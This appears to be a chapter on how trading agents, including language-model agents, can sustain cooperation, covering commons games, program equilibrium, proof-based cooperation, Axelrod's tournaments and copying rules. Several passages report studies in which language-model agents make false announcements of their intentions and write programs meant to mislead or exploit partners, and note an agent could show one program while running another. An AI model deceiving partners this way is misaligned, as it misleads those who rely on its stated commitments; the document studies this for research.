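Language models can tell each other far more than a badge can convey. This may not help, because a sentence is no harder to produce than a badge, and an agent can say one thing and do another.

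Piatti, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Cooperate or Collapse*, tested the value of talk in a fishing game. Five copies of the same language model share a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. At the end of every month the remaining fish double, up to that limit, so the five can each take 10 tons a month indefinitely. If the stock falls below 5 tons, the lake can no longer be fished. The agents choose their catches privately and talk only after the simulation announces who took what. A run lasts at most twelve months. The researchers also used the same arithmetic in scenarios about a pasture and a polluted river.

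They then removed the conversation for the four models that had sustained the resource in more than a tenth of their runs: GPT-4o, GPT-4-turbo, Claude-3 Opus and Qwen-110B. Without it, agents overused the resource by 22%, where overuse means catching more than the stock can replace. Because this test covered only models that already had some success, it doesn't show that conversation would have helped the others.

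Most of the conversation was practical. Piatti and colleagues had GPT-4-turbo sort the utterances, and it classed 54% as negotiation, 45% as sharing information and 1% as making excuses or punishing someone. One of the researchers agreed with 72% of its more detailed labels in a sample of 100. In most conversations the agents agreed on a catch limit that the lake could sustain. But an agreement to catch 10 tons is a plan for next month. It falls well short of a principle because it doesn't settle what an agent will do if another takes 20.

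Occasionally an agent did say what its cooperation depended on. Curvo, Dragomir and colleagues (2025), in *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"*, put different models in the same lake. In one exchange, a GPT-4o-mini agent had caught 20 tons in the first month, and a DeepSeek-V3 agent proposed 10 tons for everyone. The GPT-4o-mini agent agreed on condition that everyone else did the same, which is close to a plain statement of Gauthier's principle.

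The lake's survival depended on how many agents had overfished before the first conversation. With four DeepSeek-V3 agents and one GPT-4o-mini, the weaker model cut its catch after talking and the lake lasted all twelve months. With three DeepSeek-V3 agents and two GPT-4o-minis, it lasted in one run out of three. When GPT-4o-mini agents were in the majority, they emptied the lake in the first month or two, leaving few fish to make an agreement about. With four GPT-4-turbo agents and one GPT-4o-mini, the lake lasted only 3.7 months on average, so a cooperative majority was not always enough. Builders who rely on conversation to spread cooperation should let the agents talk before they first act.

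Curvo and colleagues also repeated parts of the original experiment, running each setting three times. GPT-4-turbo and GPT-4o again lasted the full year, and the weaker models again collapsed within two months. But they focused on model size and a special prompt and did not repeat the comparison between talking and silent agents, so the 22% figure still comes only from the original experiment.

Piatti and colleagues added a sentence to each agent's memory, telling it that the stock would shrink if everyone took more than a certain amount. They called this universalization, after the moral test of asking what would happen if everybody did the same, and it lengthened survival by four months on average. Curvo and colleagues found a similar benefit. But Silverio and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducibility Study*, concluded that the improvement came mainly from the number in that sentence and that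 the moral idea added little.

The conversations may have worked the same way. If one agent works out and announces that 10 tons is safe, the others benefit even if they learn nothing about each other's intentions. Two further results fit this reading. Piatti and colleagues found that a model's ability to pick a sustainable catch on its own accounted statistically for 92% of the variation in survival time between models. van Erven, Zafeirakis and colleagues (2025), in *[Re] Cooperate or Collapse*, found that models trained for reasoning did better in the game than general-purpose models of similar size. A fair test would compare silent agents who have been told the safe catch with talking agents who haven't.

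Partners also can't always believe what an agent says. *Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?* (Bhandary, Carucci and colleagues, June 2026) describes a harsher game. Twenty agents, all running on gpt-5-mini, build industry and armies, draw on a shared biosphere, and can attack their neighbours. If the biosphere runs out, everyone loses. The researchers falsely told the agents that green energy would regenerate the biosphere.

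In some runs, each agent announced whom it would attack next turn, or that it would attack nobody. The researchers compared about 18,700 announcements with what the agents then did. They found that 44% of the announcements were false when the instructions didn't mention lying, and 65% were false when the instructions permitted it. In most of the false announcements, the agent threatened an attack it didn't carry out, or named one target and then attacked another. Agents promised peace and then attacked in only 0.4% to 2% of cases.

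That last figure is a share of all announcements. An agent deciding whether to trust a neighbour needs to know what share of *peaceful promises* its neighbours break, which must be higher because many announcements were threats. That share is also the closest to Gauthier's *q*, because an empty threat doesn't make a conditional cooperator lose its cap. Some of the broken promises may not have been lies. Bhandary and colleagues counted any mismatch between word and deed, and an agent that saw new information before its next turn may have changed its plan.

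Even these unreliable announcements changed the outcome. The share of runs in which the biosphere, the agents' common resource, ran out fell from 40% to 7%. But the agents killed more of each other. Attacks rose slightly, from 303 to 334 per run, and the average share of agents still alive at the end fell from 65% to 35%. When the researchers also showed each agent how truthful its neighbours had been, the announcements became no more accurate overall, but the biosphere never ran out. These results come from one model and a game in which agents could kill each other, so they are a poor guide to how often a trading agent would break its word. They do show that builders can't assume a language model's announcements are true just because nobody told it to lie.

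### Programs that read programs

In *Program Equilibrium* (2004), the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz describes a game in which each player submits a program to a shared computer. The computer gives each program the text of the other and runs both. The programs form a program equilibrium if neither player could gain by submitting a different one.

The simplest program that cooperates compares its own text with the other program's. If Bill's program is identical to Rose's, hers hands over her cap. Otherwise, it keeps the cap. If both submit this program, they get 2 each. If Bill submits anything else, Rose's program keeps her cap and he gets 1 at most, so he has no reason to switch. Neither program has to wait for the other, because comparing texts doesn't require predicting the other's move.

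As with Philipps's default rule, renaming a single variable makes the match fail, so strangers would have to agree in advance on the exact text.

Tennenholtz also proved that the one-shot game has many program equilibria. Any average result is possible if the moves of the game can produce it and each player gets at least what they could secure alone. Two programs that always keep their caps are in equilibrium. In another equilibrium, each program checks for the other's exact text and, if it finds it, Bill's always hands over his cap while Rose's keeps hers one time in four. Rose then averages 2.25 and Bill 1.5, and Bill can't gain by switching because any other program would bring him at most 1. Readable code makes cooperation possible in a single meeting, but it doesn't guarantee cooperation or fair terms.

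#### Cooperation by proof

*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014), by Mihály Bárász, Paul Christiano and colleagues, removed the need for matching text. Their program FairBot looks for a mathematical proof that its partner will cooperate with it, then cooperates if it finds one and defects if it doesn't. FairBot is Gauthier's conditional cooperator, and two FairBots look certain to get stuck, since each seems to need the other's answer first.

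They don't get stuck, because of a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. Suppose that a formal system can prove the following about some statement: if the statement is provable, it is true. Löb showed that the system can then prove the statement itself. For Rose and Bill it works like this:

1. Take the statement "both programs cooperate", and suppose that a proof of it exists.
2. Rose's program will find the proof, which tells it that Bill's program cooperates, so it cooperates too. Bill's program does the same. The statement is therefore true.
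3. The system can carry out the reasoning of the first two steps itself. It has now proved that if the statement is provable, it is true.
4. By Löb's theorem, the system can prove the statement outright. Both programs find that proof, and both cooperate.

The second step only assumes that a proof exists, and Löb's theorem shows that one does. Two FairBots with quite different code can still cooperate, because the proof depends only on what the programs do. A defector can't exploit FairBot as long as the formal system proves only true statements.

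The same researchers built PrudentBot, which adds a second check. It also requires a proof that the partner would defect against an unconditional defector. It therefore exploits unconditional cooperators, and cooperates with FairBot and with other PrudentBots. In effect this is Danielson's reciprocal cooperator without the waiting problem. (The second proof needs a slightly stronger set of axioms. FairBot defects against a defector because no proof of the defector's cooperation exists, and a consistent system of this kind can't prove that it will never produce a false proof.)

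These results assumed programs that could search for proofs without limit. Andrew Critch showed in 2019 that a long enough finite search also works. *Cooperative and Uncooperative Institution Designs* (2022), by Critch, Michael Dennis and Stuart Russell, points out that small differences in wording can reverse the outcome. For example, if two programs each cooperate unless they can prove that their partner will defect, both defect, even though their rule sounds more trusting than FairBot's. This happens because the four steps above also work for the statement "both programs defect".

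#### Cooperation by simulation

Caspar Oesterheld's *Robust Program Equilibrium* (2019) describes a method that needs no proofs. With some small probability, say one in ten, Rose's program cooperates without looking at Bill's. Otherwise, it runs Bill's program against Rose's and copies the move Bill's program makes. If Bill's program follows the same rule, it may run Rose's in turn, and so on. The chain eventually ends because each program has a one-in-ten chance of cooperating without running the other. Each earlier program then copies that move, so Rose and Bill both cooperate. The chain is ten programs long on average.

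The drawback is that Rose gives her cap to an unconditional defector one time in ten. She can reduce the probability to one in a hundred, but the average chain then grows to a hundred programs.

Oesterheld's program is a conditional cooperator, and turning it into a reciprocal one is harder than it looks. The obvious way is to have Rose's program also run Bill's against an unconditional defector, and cooperate only if Bill's program defects there. But Bill's program cooperates blindly one time in ten, so it fails this test one time in ten. At each level of the chain, a failed test is about as likely as the blind cooperation that ends the chain successfully. Two such programs would therefore cooperate in only about half of their meetings, and making blind cooperation rarer wouldn't help.

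This is how Rose's program would treat four kinds of partner under each method:

| Rose's program | Exact copy | Same rule in other words | Unconditional cooperator | Unconditional defector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Text comparison** | Cooperates | Defects | Defects | Defects |
| **Proof (FairBot)** | Cooperates | Cooperates | Cooperates | Defects |
| **Proof with second check (PrudentBot)** | Cooperates | Cooperates | Defects | Defects |
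| **Simulation with random stopping** | Cooperates | Cooperates | Cooperates | Usually defects |

Text comparison solves the waiting problem only between exact copies, and random stopping solves it for conditional cooperators. Proof also solves it for reciprocal cooperators, including those whose designers have never met, but both programs must be simple enough to prove things about.

All of these methods also depend on Bill running the code that he shows. Tennenholtz's shared computer guarantees this by executing the files that the players submit. There is no such guarantee when trading agents run on their owners' machines. Like the mimic with the blue badge, an agent could display FairBot while running a defector.

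### Language models as readers of code

Nobody can prove much about what a language model will do, because its behaviour comes from billions of numbers rather than a short list of instructions. But a model can write a short program to play on its behalf, and it can read the programs that other models write. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) tested both abilities in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) presented the same basic idea at about the same time, treating language models as approximate interpreters of other agents' code. It acknowledges that Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner's work came first.

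For the reading test, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner used 239 programs that people had written for the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Each model read the code and predicted whether the program would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates. The best model, o4-mini, was right 88% of the time when the researchers removed the comments and any class names that revealed the strategy. It was still right 84% of the time when they replaced every name in the code with a meaningless string, so it wasn't just recognising strategies such as tit for tat by name. Models were noticeably worse at predicting programs that involve chance.

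Gauthier's condition gives a rough idea of whether that is good enough. Suppose that agents judge each partner correctly 88% of the time, and that their errors are independent. Two conditional cooperators will both judge correctly in about 77% of their meetings, while a conditional cooperator will mistake a defector for a fellow cooperator in 12% of theirs. The ratio is about 6.5, so conditional cooperation would be more advantageous than defection once about 18% of the population practised it. At 84% accuracy, the threshold rises to roughly 29%.

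The estimate is generous for two reasons. The programs in the test came from a public library, and nobody had written them to fool a reader. The question was also easy, because it didn't require a model to distinguish an unconditional cooperator from a tit-for-tat player, as Danielson's principle does. Both cooperate in all ten rounds against an unconditional cooperator, so a model could answer perfectly and still be unable to tell them apart.

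In a second experiment, agents wrote programs to play against each other. All the agents ran on the model Kimi-K2 and differed only in their instructions. Some had to maximise their payoff, some had to do so without deceiving or exploiting anyone, and the rest could use deception where it helped. They played ten matches, rewriting their programs between matches after seeing the partner's last program and the results. One game was a ten-round prisoner's dilemma. In the other, the Coin Game, two players collect coins on a grid, and a player loses two points when the partner takes a coin of that player's colour.

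Only the agents allowed to deceive made regular use of feints, programs whose main purpose seemed to be to mislead the reader (as classified by GPT-4o). These agents also tried hardest to exploit weaknesses in their partner's code, but they did not score substantially more than their opponents. The agents that had to play fair wrote mostly defensive programs and lost only moderately to the other two kinds. The attempts at exploitation show a risk of openness that the theory leaves out. FairBot can safely publish its code because it has no flaws to exploit, but a hastily written program may have several.

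Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then used the average payoffs to calculate which kind of agent would spread if the more successful kinds grew at the expense of the others. In the Coin Game, the plain payoff maximisers took over. In the prisoner's dilemma, the population could settle on either the fair agents or the deceptive ones, depending on the starting mix. Every agent's code was open to inspection throughout, but that alone did not ensure cooperation.

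The agents' programs also examined the partner's code much less after the first match. In the prisoner's dilemma, the programs became simpler as the agents replaced the code-reading parts with variants of tit for tat. With ten rounds in a match, a program can observe what its partner does, which is easier than working it out from the source code. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about the one-shot game, where reading code matters most, though a program in that game may also be able to probe its partner with test cases before moving.

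## Testing principles against one another

Rose can learn about Bill's principle by watching what he does instead of reading it. The language models' programs mostly came to do this in their ten-round matches. There are two ways to test a principle by its behaviour. In a probe, Rose's agent tries a move or two on Bill's agent to find out how to treat him. In a tournament, a designer makes many principles play one another and compares their scores before anyone adopts them. A probe takes place during real trade, so a clumsy one costs Rose caps. A tournament uses only computing time, but its result may not hold for partners who weren't in it.

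### Probing a partner

As long as Bill hands over his cap every week, Rose can't tell whether he would continue if she cheated. Danielson's reciprocal cooperator needs this information, and without access to Bill's code, Rose can get it only by keeping a cap once and seeing what he does.

If Bill plays tit for tat, Rose loses only 1 by defecting once to test him. She earns 3 in the week she defects and nothing the next week, when he retaliates while she hands over her cap to make peace. She would have earned 4 over those two weeks by cooperating. If Bill is an unconditional cooperator, she can keep defecting and earn 1 more each week. With ten rounds left, Rose gains on average from the test if more than one partner in eleven is an unconditional cooperator and the rest play tit for tat. But Bill may play grim trigger, which cooperates until its partner first defects and then defects for the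 rest of the match. The test would then end their cooperation, and Rose would earn at most 12 over the ten rounds instead of 20.

An agent that tests a partner also has to interpret the response correctly. *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (Payne and Alloui-Cros, 2025) describes a program called Prober that opens by cooperating, defecting and cooperating again. If the partner cooperates throughout, Prober plays tit for tat from then on. If the partner responds to the test defection by defecting, Prober treats it as uncooperative and defects until the end. This misjudges tit for tat, which would have retaliated once and then gone back to cooperating. A reciprocal cooperator would instead cooperate with the partner that retaliated and exploit the one that tolerated the defection.

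The philosopher Louis Marinoff built agents that probe for much longer. As Orr describes them, they play at random for the first 100 rounds of a 1,000-round match, record how the partner responds, and then choose the moves they expect to score best against that partner. They did well against every other type of agent in Marinoff's tournament but badly against their own type. When two of them meet, each spends the first 100 rounds recording random moves that don't respond to its own. Defecting is the best reply to a partner like that, so they tend to end up defecting against each other.

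The agents lose far more caps by failing to recognise each other than by probing. If both cooperate half the time during the random phase, they average 1.5 caps a round, or 150 in all, where steady cooperation would have earned them 200. If they then defect for the remaining 900 rounds, they earn 900 caps instead of 1,800. The principle would also look better in a small trial than after it has spread, because agents that follow it meet each other more often as more agents copy it.

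Researchers can try to follow a language model's inferences as it makes them. *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* (2026) describes a reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, playing a repeated dilemma against a fixed opponent. After each sentence of the model's written reasoning, the researchers measured how likely the model thought it was that the opponent would always cooperate, and how likely the model itself was to defect. A designer could use these measurements to see whether a model starts to exploit a partner once it is confident that the partner won't retaliate.

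### Axelrod's tournaments

Fourteen programs entered Axelrod's first tournament, and he added one that moved at random. Each played every other program and a copy of itself, in matches of 200 rounds. In each round, a player earned 5 points for defecting against a cooperator, 3 for mutual cooperation, 1 for mutual defection and none for cooperating with a defector. Tit for tat, which Rapoport had submitted, was the simplest entry and won with the highest average score.

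The second tournament tested whether tit for tat's first win was a fluke. *More Effective Choice in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Axelrod, 1980) reports that tit for tat won again, in a field of 62 entries. The entrants knew the results of the first tournament and could design their programs accordingly. They no longer knew how long a match would last, so they couldn't plan to defect in the final round. Every pair played five matches, which ranged from 63 to 308 rounds and averaged 151.

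Tit for tat came first in Axelrod's tournaments without ever scoring more than its partner in a match. It defects only after its partner has defected, so it can at best tie. It had the highest average score because it cooperated profitably with many partners and lost little to the others. If Axelrod had counted matches won, tit for tat would have had no wins, while an unconditional defector would never have lost.

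According to Axelrod, tit for tat succeeded because it is never the first to defect, it retaliates, it forgives, it doesn't try to outdo its partner, and it is easy to understand.

An ordinary tournament gives every entry the same weight, but if people copy successful programs, the weak ones become rare and the survivors face stiffer competition. Axelrod therefore reran the tournament many times, with each entry's share of the population depending on its score in the previous run. Game theorists call the general form of this rule replicator dynamics. A few programs that were never the first to defect came to dominate. Programs that relied on exploiting others declined once those others had disappeared.

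Three principles are enough to reproduce this effect. Let an unconditional cooperator, an unconditional defector and tit for tat each play ten rounds of the cap exchange against all three, including a copy of themselves:

| | Unconditional cooperator | Unconditional defector | Tit for tat | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Unconditional cooperator** | 20 | 0 | 20 | 40 |
| **Unconditional defector** | 30 | 10 | 12 | 52 |
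| **Tit for tat** | 20 | 9 | 20 | 49 |

The defector wins this tournament. Now suppose each principle starts with a third of the population, and after every run its share is multiplied by its average score divided by the population's average. The defectors grow at first and reach 43% after four runs, while unconditional cooperators fall to 16%. The defectors then have few unconditional cooperators left to exploit and score less than tit for tat, so they begin to shrink. After twelve runs, tit for tat has 81% of the population, defectors have 13% and unconditional cooperators have 6%. A designer who adopted the winner of the first run would have chosen a principle that soon declined.

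### How likely another round must be

Tit for tat can hold out against defectors only if matches last long enough. Let *w* be the chance that another round follows the current one. A match then lasts 1/(1 − *w*) rounds on average. Suppose nearly everyone plays tit for tat, and Rose considers switching to unconditional defection.

If she keeps to tit for tat, she earns 2 in every round, or 2/(1 − *w*) in all. If she defects throughout, she earns 3 in the first round and 1 in each later one, or 3 + *w*/(1 − *w*). Multiplying both totals by 1 − *w* gives 2 and 3 − 2*w*, so tit for tat earns more when *w* is greater than one half, which means that matches last more than two rounds on average.

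Rose might instead alternate between defecting and cooperating, which would earn her 3 and 0 in turn against tit for tat. With these payoffs, tit for tat again resists her when *w* exceeds one half. With Axelrod's payoffs, it still resists unconditional defectors when *w* exceeds one half, but resists alternation only when *w* exceeds two thirds, because exploiting a partner every second round earns more under those payoffs.

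This condition applies to a population that already plays tit for tat. A lone tit-for-tat player among defectors loses a cap's worth in the first round of every match and never gets it back. If *w* is 0.9, so that matches average ten rounds, tit for tat does better than defection once more than a ninth of the population plays it and the rest defect.

### The field and the length of play

The defector's victory in the three-entry tournament depends on which other principles are entered. If grim trigger is added, which behaves exactly like tit for tat towards those three, tit for tat totals 69 and the defector 64. Neither principle has changed, and the results between them are the same as before. The defector loses its lead because the field now includes one more partner that punishes it.

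The new result also depends on how long the matches are. If the same four entries play three-round matches, the defector wins 22 to 20. At five rounds it ties with tit for tat, and from six rounds on tit for tat is ahead.

Axelrod proved that no single principle can do best regardless of which others it meets, if the future matters enough, and Orr reports that a later essay by Burkholder defends this result. The result holds because an agent must choose its first move before seeing any of its partner's, so it cannot do its best against both an unconditional cooperator and grim trigger. Against the unconditional cooperator, the best principle defects from the start and earns 30 over ten rounds. Against grim trigger, an agent that defects in the first round can earn at most 12, when it could have earned at least 20.

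Only the report of Axelrod's first tournament survives, but the programs from the second still exist, in the old computer language Fortran. Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament*, got them running again and repeated the tournament 25,000 times. Tit for tat won about 63% of the repeats. A program by Otto Borufsen, which came third in the original tournament, won 31%. It plays much like tit for tat, but it can break out of a cycle of retaliation, and every 25 moves it checks whether its partner seems random or mostly hostile. Axelrod ran the tournament only once, so with different random numbers Borufsen's program might have won.

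The field suited tit for tat because many entrants had seen it win the first tournament and wrote programs that resembled it or cooperated well with it. Players cooperated in 75% of all moves. Knight and colleagues then added newer programs from a library of 209. They ran a tournament for every possible set of one to four additions, nearly 79 million in all. The original entries still made up most of the field, and tit for tat came first in about 85% of the tournaments with one added program, 61% of those with three and 75% of those with four.

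When all 209 took part, for a total of 272 entries, it fell out of the top sixteen. Borufsen's program did best among the originals, in sixteenth place. Automated training had produced eleven of the top sixteen programs. The leaders cooperated readily with one another and did well partly by exploiting weaker entries.

Knight and colleagues cite earlier work by Nikoleta Glynatsi, Vincent Knight and Marc Harper, who compared principles over a large number of varied tournaments, for advice that holds across many conditions. Two of Axelrod's properties still apply, with qualifications. An agent should avoid defecting first if matches are long or players make no errors, and it should return both cooperation and defection, retaliating readily in short matches and forgiving more when errors are common. The other recommendations depart from Axelrod. A successful principle may be clever, should be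 a little envious of its partner's score, and should adjust its level of cooperation to the population's average. To make that adjustment, an agent must know or work out what kind of population it has joined.

### Errors

Real agents sometimes make a move they didn't intend, for example because a message arrives late or a program misreads an order. Tit for tat performs badly with such errors, which game theorists call noise.

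Suppose Rose and Bill both play tit for tat and are both cooperating when Rose keeps her cap by accident. Bill retaliates in the next round, while Rose copies his earlier cooperation. Then she retaliates for his retaliation, and they continue to take turns exploiting each other. Each alternately earns 3 and 0, an average of 1.5 a round. This continues until one of them makes another error. Half the time that error restores mutual cooperation, and half the time it sets off mutual defection, which lasts until another error starts the alternation again.

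Over a long match they spend a quarter of their time cooperating, half of it alternating and a quarter defecting, so they average ¼ × 2 + ½ × 1.5 + ¼ × 1 = 1.5 a round instead of 2. Rarer errors don't change this long-run average, because they lengthen each phase in the same proportion. They do help in short matches, many of which end before the first error. If each player errs once in a hundred moves, that error comes after about fifty rounds on average.

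Two well-known alternatives recover by themselves. Generous tit for tat forgives some defections, say one in three, so it leaves the alternation after about three rounds. Win-stay, lose-shift repeats its last move if it earned 2 or 3 and changes it if it earned 0 or 1. After an accidental defection, two such players defect together once and then both return to cooperation. The table gives the average payoff per round in a long match with very rare errors:

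| Principle | Against a copy of itself | Against an unconditional defector |
|---|---|---|
| **Tit for tat** | 1.5 | 1 |
| **Grim trigger** | 1 | 1 |
| **Generous tit for tat (forgives one in three)** | 2 | 0.67 |
| **Win-stay, lose-shift** | 2 | 0.5 |

The principles that repair errors best are also the easiest for a defector to exploit, so the choice between them depends on whether accidents or defectors are more common. A designer may also not want win-stay, lose-shift to keep defecting after it defects by accident against an unconditional cooperator, which it does because the defection earns 3.

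Knight and colleagues reran Axelrod's tournament with a 1% chance that any move would flip. Cooperation fell from 75% to 65%, and the ranking changed a good deal. Borufsen's program dropped to tenth but still finished ahead of tit for tat, and the new winner cooperated slightly less than the average. Knight and colleagues add that the rerun was hardly fair to the entrants, who might have built in more forgiveness if Axelrod had told them to expect errors.

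### Language models against the classics

A language model has no short rule that a designer can look up, so the designer has to infer its principle from how it plays. Payne and Alloui-Cros entered models from OpenAI and Google in a tournament with ten classic programs, including tit for tat, grim trigger and Prober. They started with two copies of each, for 24 agents, and used Axelrod's payoffs. Each match had a fixed probability of ending after every move, and they told the models that probability. After each of five phases, they adjusted the number of copies according to the scores.

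The models mostly competed well, but their results differed sharply when matches were very short. With a 75% chance of ending after each round, *w* is only 0.25, well below the one half that tit for tat needs. Google's gemini-2.5-flash cooperated in 2% of its moves and grew from two agents to sixteen, while OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini cooperated in 96% of its moves and had disappeared by the third phase. The only other survivor was a version of tit for tat that opens with a defection. With a 10% chance of ending, gpt-4o-mini did slightly better than Gemini, and the biggest winner was a classic program that estimates from the moves so far which of four simple principles its partner follows.

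With a 25% chance of ending, the number of copies of each principle didn't change in five phases. Payne and Alloui-Cros call this an "equilibrium sweet spot", but their arithmetic may explain it. They divided each principle's score by the average, squared the result, multiplied it by the principle's number of copies and rounded to a whole agent. A principle with two copies therefore had to beat the average by about 12% to gain a third. Smaller differences could persist through every phase without changing the number of copies.

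Their most useful measure for a designer is how often an agent cooperates after each possible outcome of the previous round. These figures come from a tournament between three language models, a random agent and the program that estimates its partner's principle. The last two rows follow from the definitions of the classic principles:

| Cooperates after | Mutual cooperation | Being exploited | Exploiting its partner | Mutual defection |
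|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Claude 3 Haiku** | 99% | 63% | 65% | 40% |
| **gpt-4o-mini** | 100% | 47% | 32% | 16% |
| **gemini-2.5-flash** | 99% | 9% | 16% | 15% |
| **Tit for tat** | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| **Grim trigger** | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

None of the models played tit for tat. Gemini came closest to grim trigger, since it seldom cooperated again after any defection, including its own. The five models differ little in the first column, so a designer who saw them only with cooperative partners would have thought them much alike.

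Payne and Alloui-Cros tested small models, all of them now old, and ran each condition only once. A survey, *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), also reports that models differ. Three other models were at least as cooperative as a typical person over 100 rounds, while GPT-4 switched permanently to defection after a single bad experience. In *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models*, Singh, Radhakrishna and Gulwani (2025) entered language models against 240 classic programs and judged them as good as the best of these. But they based this partly on the number of matches won, a measure on which tit for tat scores poorly. They also tested only ten people, and they contradict themselves about whether the models adapted to a changed opponent faster or more slowly than people did.

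Other researchers ask a model to write a complete principle in advance, which a computer then plays. Zúñiga Bolívar (2026), in *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems*, had four newer models write 25 aggressive, 25 cooperative and 25 neutral principles under each of three styles of prompt. These met in 1,000-round matches. A simulation then took twelve agents, each with one of the three attitudes, and repeatedly replaced one agent with a copy of another, favouring high scorers, until all twelve had the same attitude. If scores had made no difference, each attitude would have taken over in proportion to its starting share. The table compares that baseline with the results, averaged over the twelve combinations of model and prompt:

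| Aggressive agents at the start | Takeovers expected by chance | Takeovers without errors | Takeovers with 10% errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| **4 of 12** | 33% | 13% | 29% |
| **8 of 12** | 67% | 42% | 65% |

Without errors, aggressive principles did much worse than chance, even when they started in the majority. When one move in ten went wrong, they did about as well as chance, so the more cooperative principles lost nearly all their advantage. Zúñiga Bolívar emphasises that the cooperative attitude was the most common winner in ten of the twelve error-free combinations with equal starting numbers. This is weaker evidence for the cooperative attitude than it seems, because cooperative and neutral principles cooperated almost perfectly with each other and several of the ten were near-ties between them.

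### Designing a tournament

The simplest field for a first test contains an unconditional cooperator, an unconditional defector, tit for tat, grim trigger and a random player, because each exposes a different weakness. It should also contain a copy of the principle under test, or the test will miss a fault like that of Marinoff's agents. Scores against a few well-chosen opponents can closely predict results against a larger field. Axelrod found that scores against five of the entries accounted for 98% of the variation in overall results, and Knight and colleagues got 96% in their reruns. However, those five suited that field, and a different population would need its own set of opponents.

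Fixed opponents also make models comparable, because every model faces the same behaviour. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) uses them for this reason. Its prompts include the number of rounds, ten, which can lead a model to reason backwards from the last one. A designer studying trade without a known end should leave out the number of rounds and end each match at random.

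If every entry in a tournament counts equally, five slightly different versions of tit for tat count five times. Weighting opponents by how often the agent is likely to meet them makes more sense. If the likely mix is unknown, the designer can try several and see whether the winner changes, or rerun the tournament as Axelrod did, using each round's scores to set the weights for the next.

Closer contests need more repeats. In the reruns of Axelrod's tournament, tit for tat averaged 2.878 points a move and Borufsen's program 2.861, and a program other than tit for tat won more than a third of single runs. The 95% margin of error on a win rate like tit for tat's would be nearly ten percentage points either way with a hundred runs, and about four with five hundred. Running that many is practical when models write programs, because the programs can then play as often as necessary without further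 responses from the model. Payne and Alloui-Cros instead needed a fresh response from a model for each of nearly 32,000 moves. In Zúñiga Bolívar's *Not a Monolith* (2026), which repeats the earlier test on four Chinese models, generating 1,800 principles cost about $40.

Translating a principle into code can change it. Zúñiga Bolívar first let each model translate its own prose, so a good strategy could do badly because the model coded it badly. In the later study, one model translated everything. Even then, the results varied with the translator. The cooperative attitude won most often in six of twelve combinations with one translator and in nine with another. Knight and colleagues found a bug in the program that had come second in 1980. One of its variables kept its value from one match to the next. With the bug fixed, the program came twelfth.

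Some opponents should be kept back for the final test. The entrants to Axelrod's second tournament had studied the first, and language models have presumably read about both. When Zúñiga Bolívar disguised the dilemma as an ordinary situation such as a trade negotiation, aggressive principles written by Gemini 2.5 Flash took over in 24% of runs instead of 2%, which suggests that a test in textbook language can make a model look more cooperative than it is. Automated training poses a more direct risk, since a program may be scored against the same opponents whose habits it learnt in training. A designer can guard against this by choosing a principle using one set of opponents and scoring it once against another, ideally written by somebody else. If the designer then adjusts the principle to do better against the second set, the next test needs new opponents.

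## Choosing a rule for copying

A principle that wins a tournament spreads only if agents copy it, so the designer also has to write a copying rule. Among the five traders in the opening example, the agent with the lowest score copied one with the highest. This rule assumed that every agent could see every score, that the size of the lead did not matter, and that the copier adopted the whole principle. Changing any of these assumptions can change which principle spreads, even when the game and the agents stay the same.

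### Whom to observe and what to compare

*Imitation dynamics on networks with incomplete information* points out that most copying rules in published models assume an agent sees either all of its neighbours or only one. An agent that copies its highest-scoring neighbour needs to see them all. Trading agents with different owners are more likely to know the score of only one recent partner.

Agents could consider more than score when choosing whom to copy. In *Social Order in Artificial Worlds* (Macy, 1998), the sociologist Michael Macy suggests that conspicuous generosity might attract followers even though it exposes the generous agent to exploitation. He compares this to the peacock's tail, which shortens the bird's life but wins it mates. A designer could apply this idea by having agents choose whom to copy from those with a reputation for fair dealing.

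The designer also has to define success. If agents compare total scores, those that trade most look best. A defector that makes twenty trades with other defectors earns 20, while a conditional cooperator that makes eight trades with other conditional cooperators earns only 16, although it earns twice as much per trade. Comparing average scores per trade avoids this problem.

Agents that copy whoever creates the most joint gain already care about their partners' returns, and the proposal is meant for agents that don't. Under that rule, which counts what both partners earn together, unconditional and conditional cooperators would tie for first place in the table of the four agents' payoffs with 14 each, ahead of the reciprocal cooperator with 13 and the defector with 9.

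### Copying in proportion to the advantage

The economist Karl Schlag showed that the obvious rule, copying anyone who has done better, can spread the worse of two principles when payoffs depend partly on luck.

In *Why Imitate, and If So, How?* (Schlag, 1998), agents repeatedly choose between actions with uncertain payoffs. After each round, an agent sees one other agent's action and payoff, and remembers nothing from earlier rounds. Schlag looked for rules that never lower an agent's expected payoff, no matter what payoffs the actions yield.

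If agents copy whoever earned more in the latest round, a worse principle can replace a better one. Suppose a safe principle always earns 1, while a risky one earns 3 four times in ten and otherwise nothing. The risky principle earns more on average, 1.2, but an agent using the safe one is ahead in six out of ten comparisons. Risky agents therefore switch to the safe principle more often than safe agents switch to the risky one, and the safe principle takes over.

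Schlag proved that the best rule has three properties. An agent changes only by copying the agent it observed, never copies one that did worse, and copies one that did better with a probability proportional to the difference in payoff. In the cap exchange the largest possible difference is 3, so the probability can be as high as a third of the difference. At that rate, a safe agent that sees a payoff of 3 switches with probability 2/3, and a risky agent that has earned nothing switches with probability 1/3. When a safe and a risky agent observe each other, the safe agent switches in 0.4 × 2/3, or 27%, of cases and the risky agent in 0.6 × 1/3, or 20%, so the risky principle, which is the better one, spreads.

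The proportional rule works because it gives more weight to large, infrequent wins than to small, frequent ones. Agents could instead compare averages over many trades. After twenty-five trades, the risky principle would have the higher average about 73% of the time, and copying the better scorer would do little harm. But waiting that long slows the spread, and an agent may keep losing caps in the meantime.

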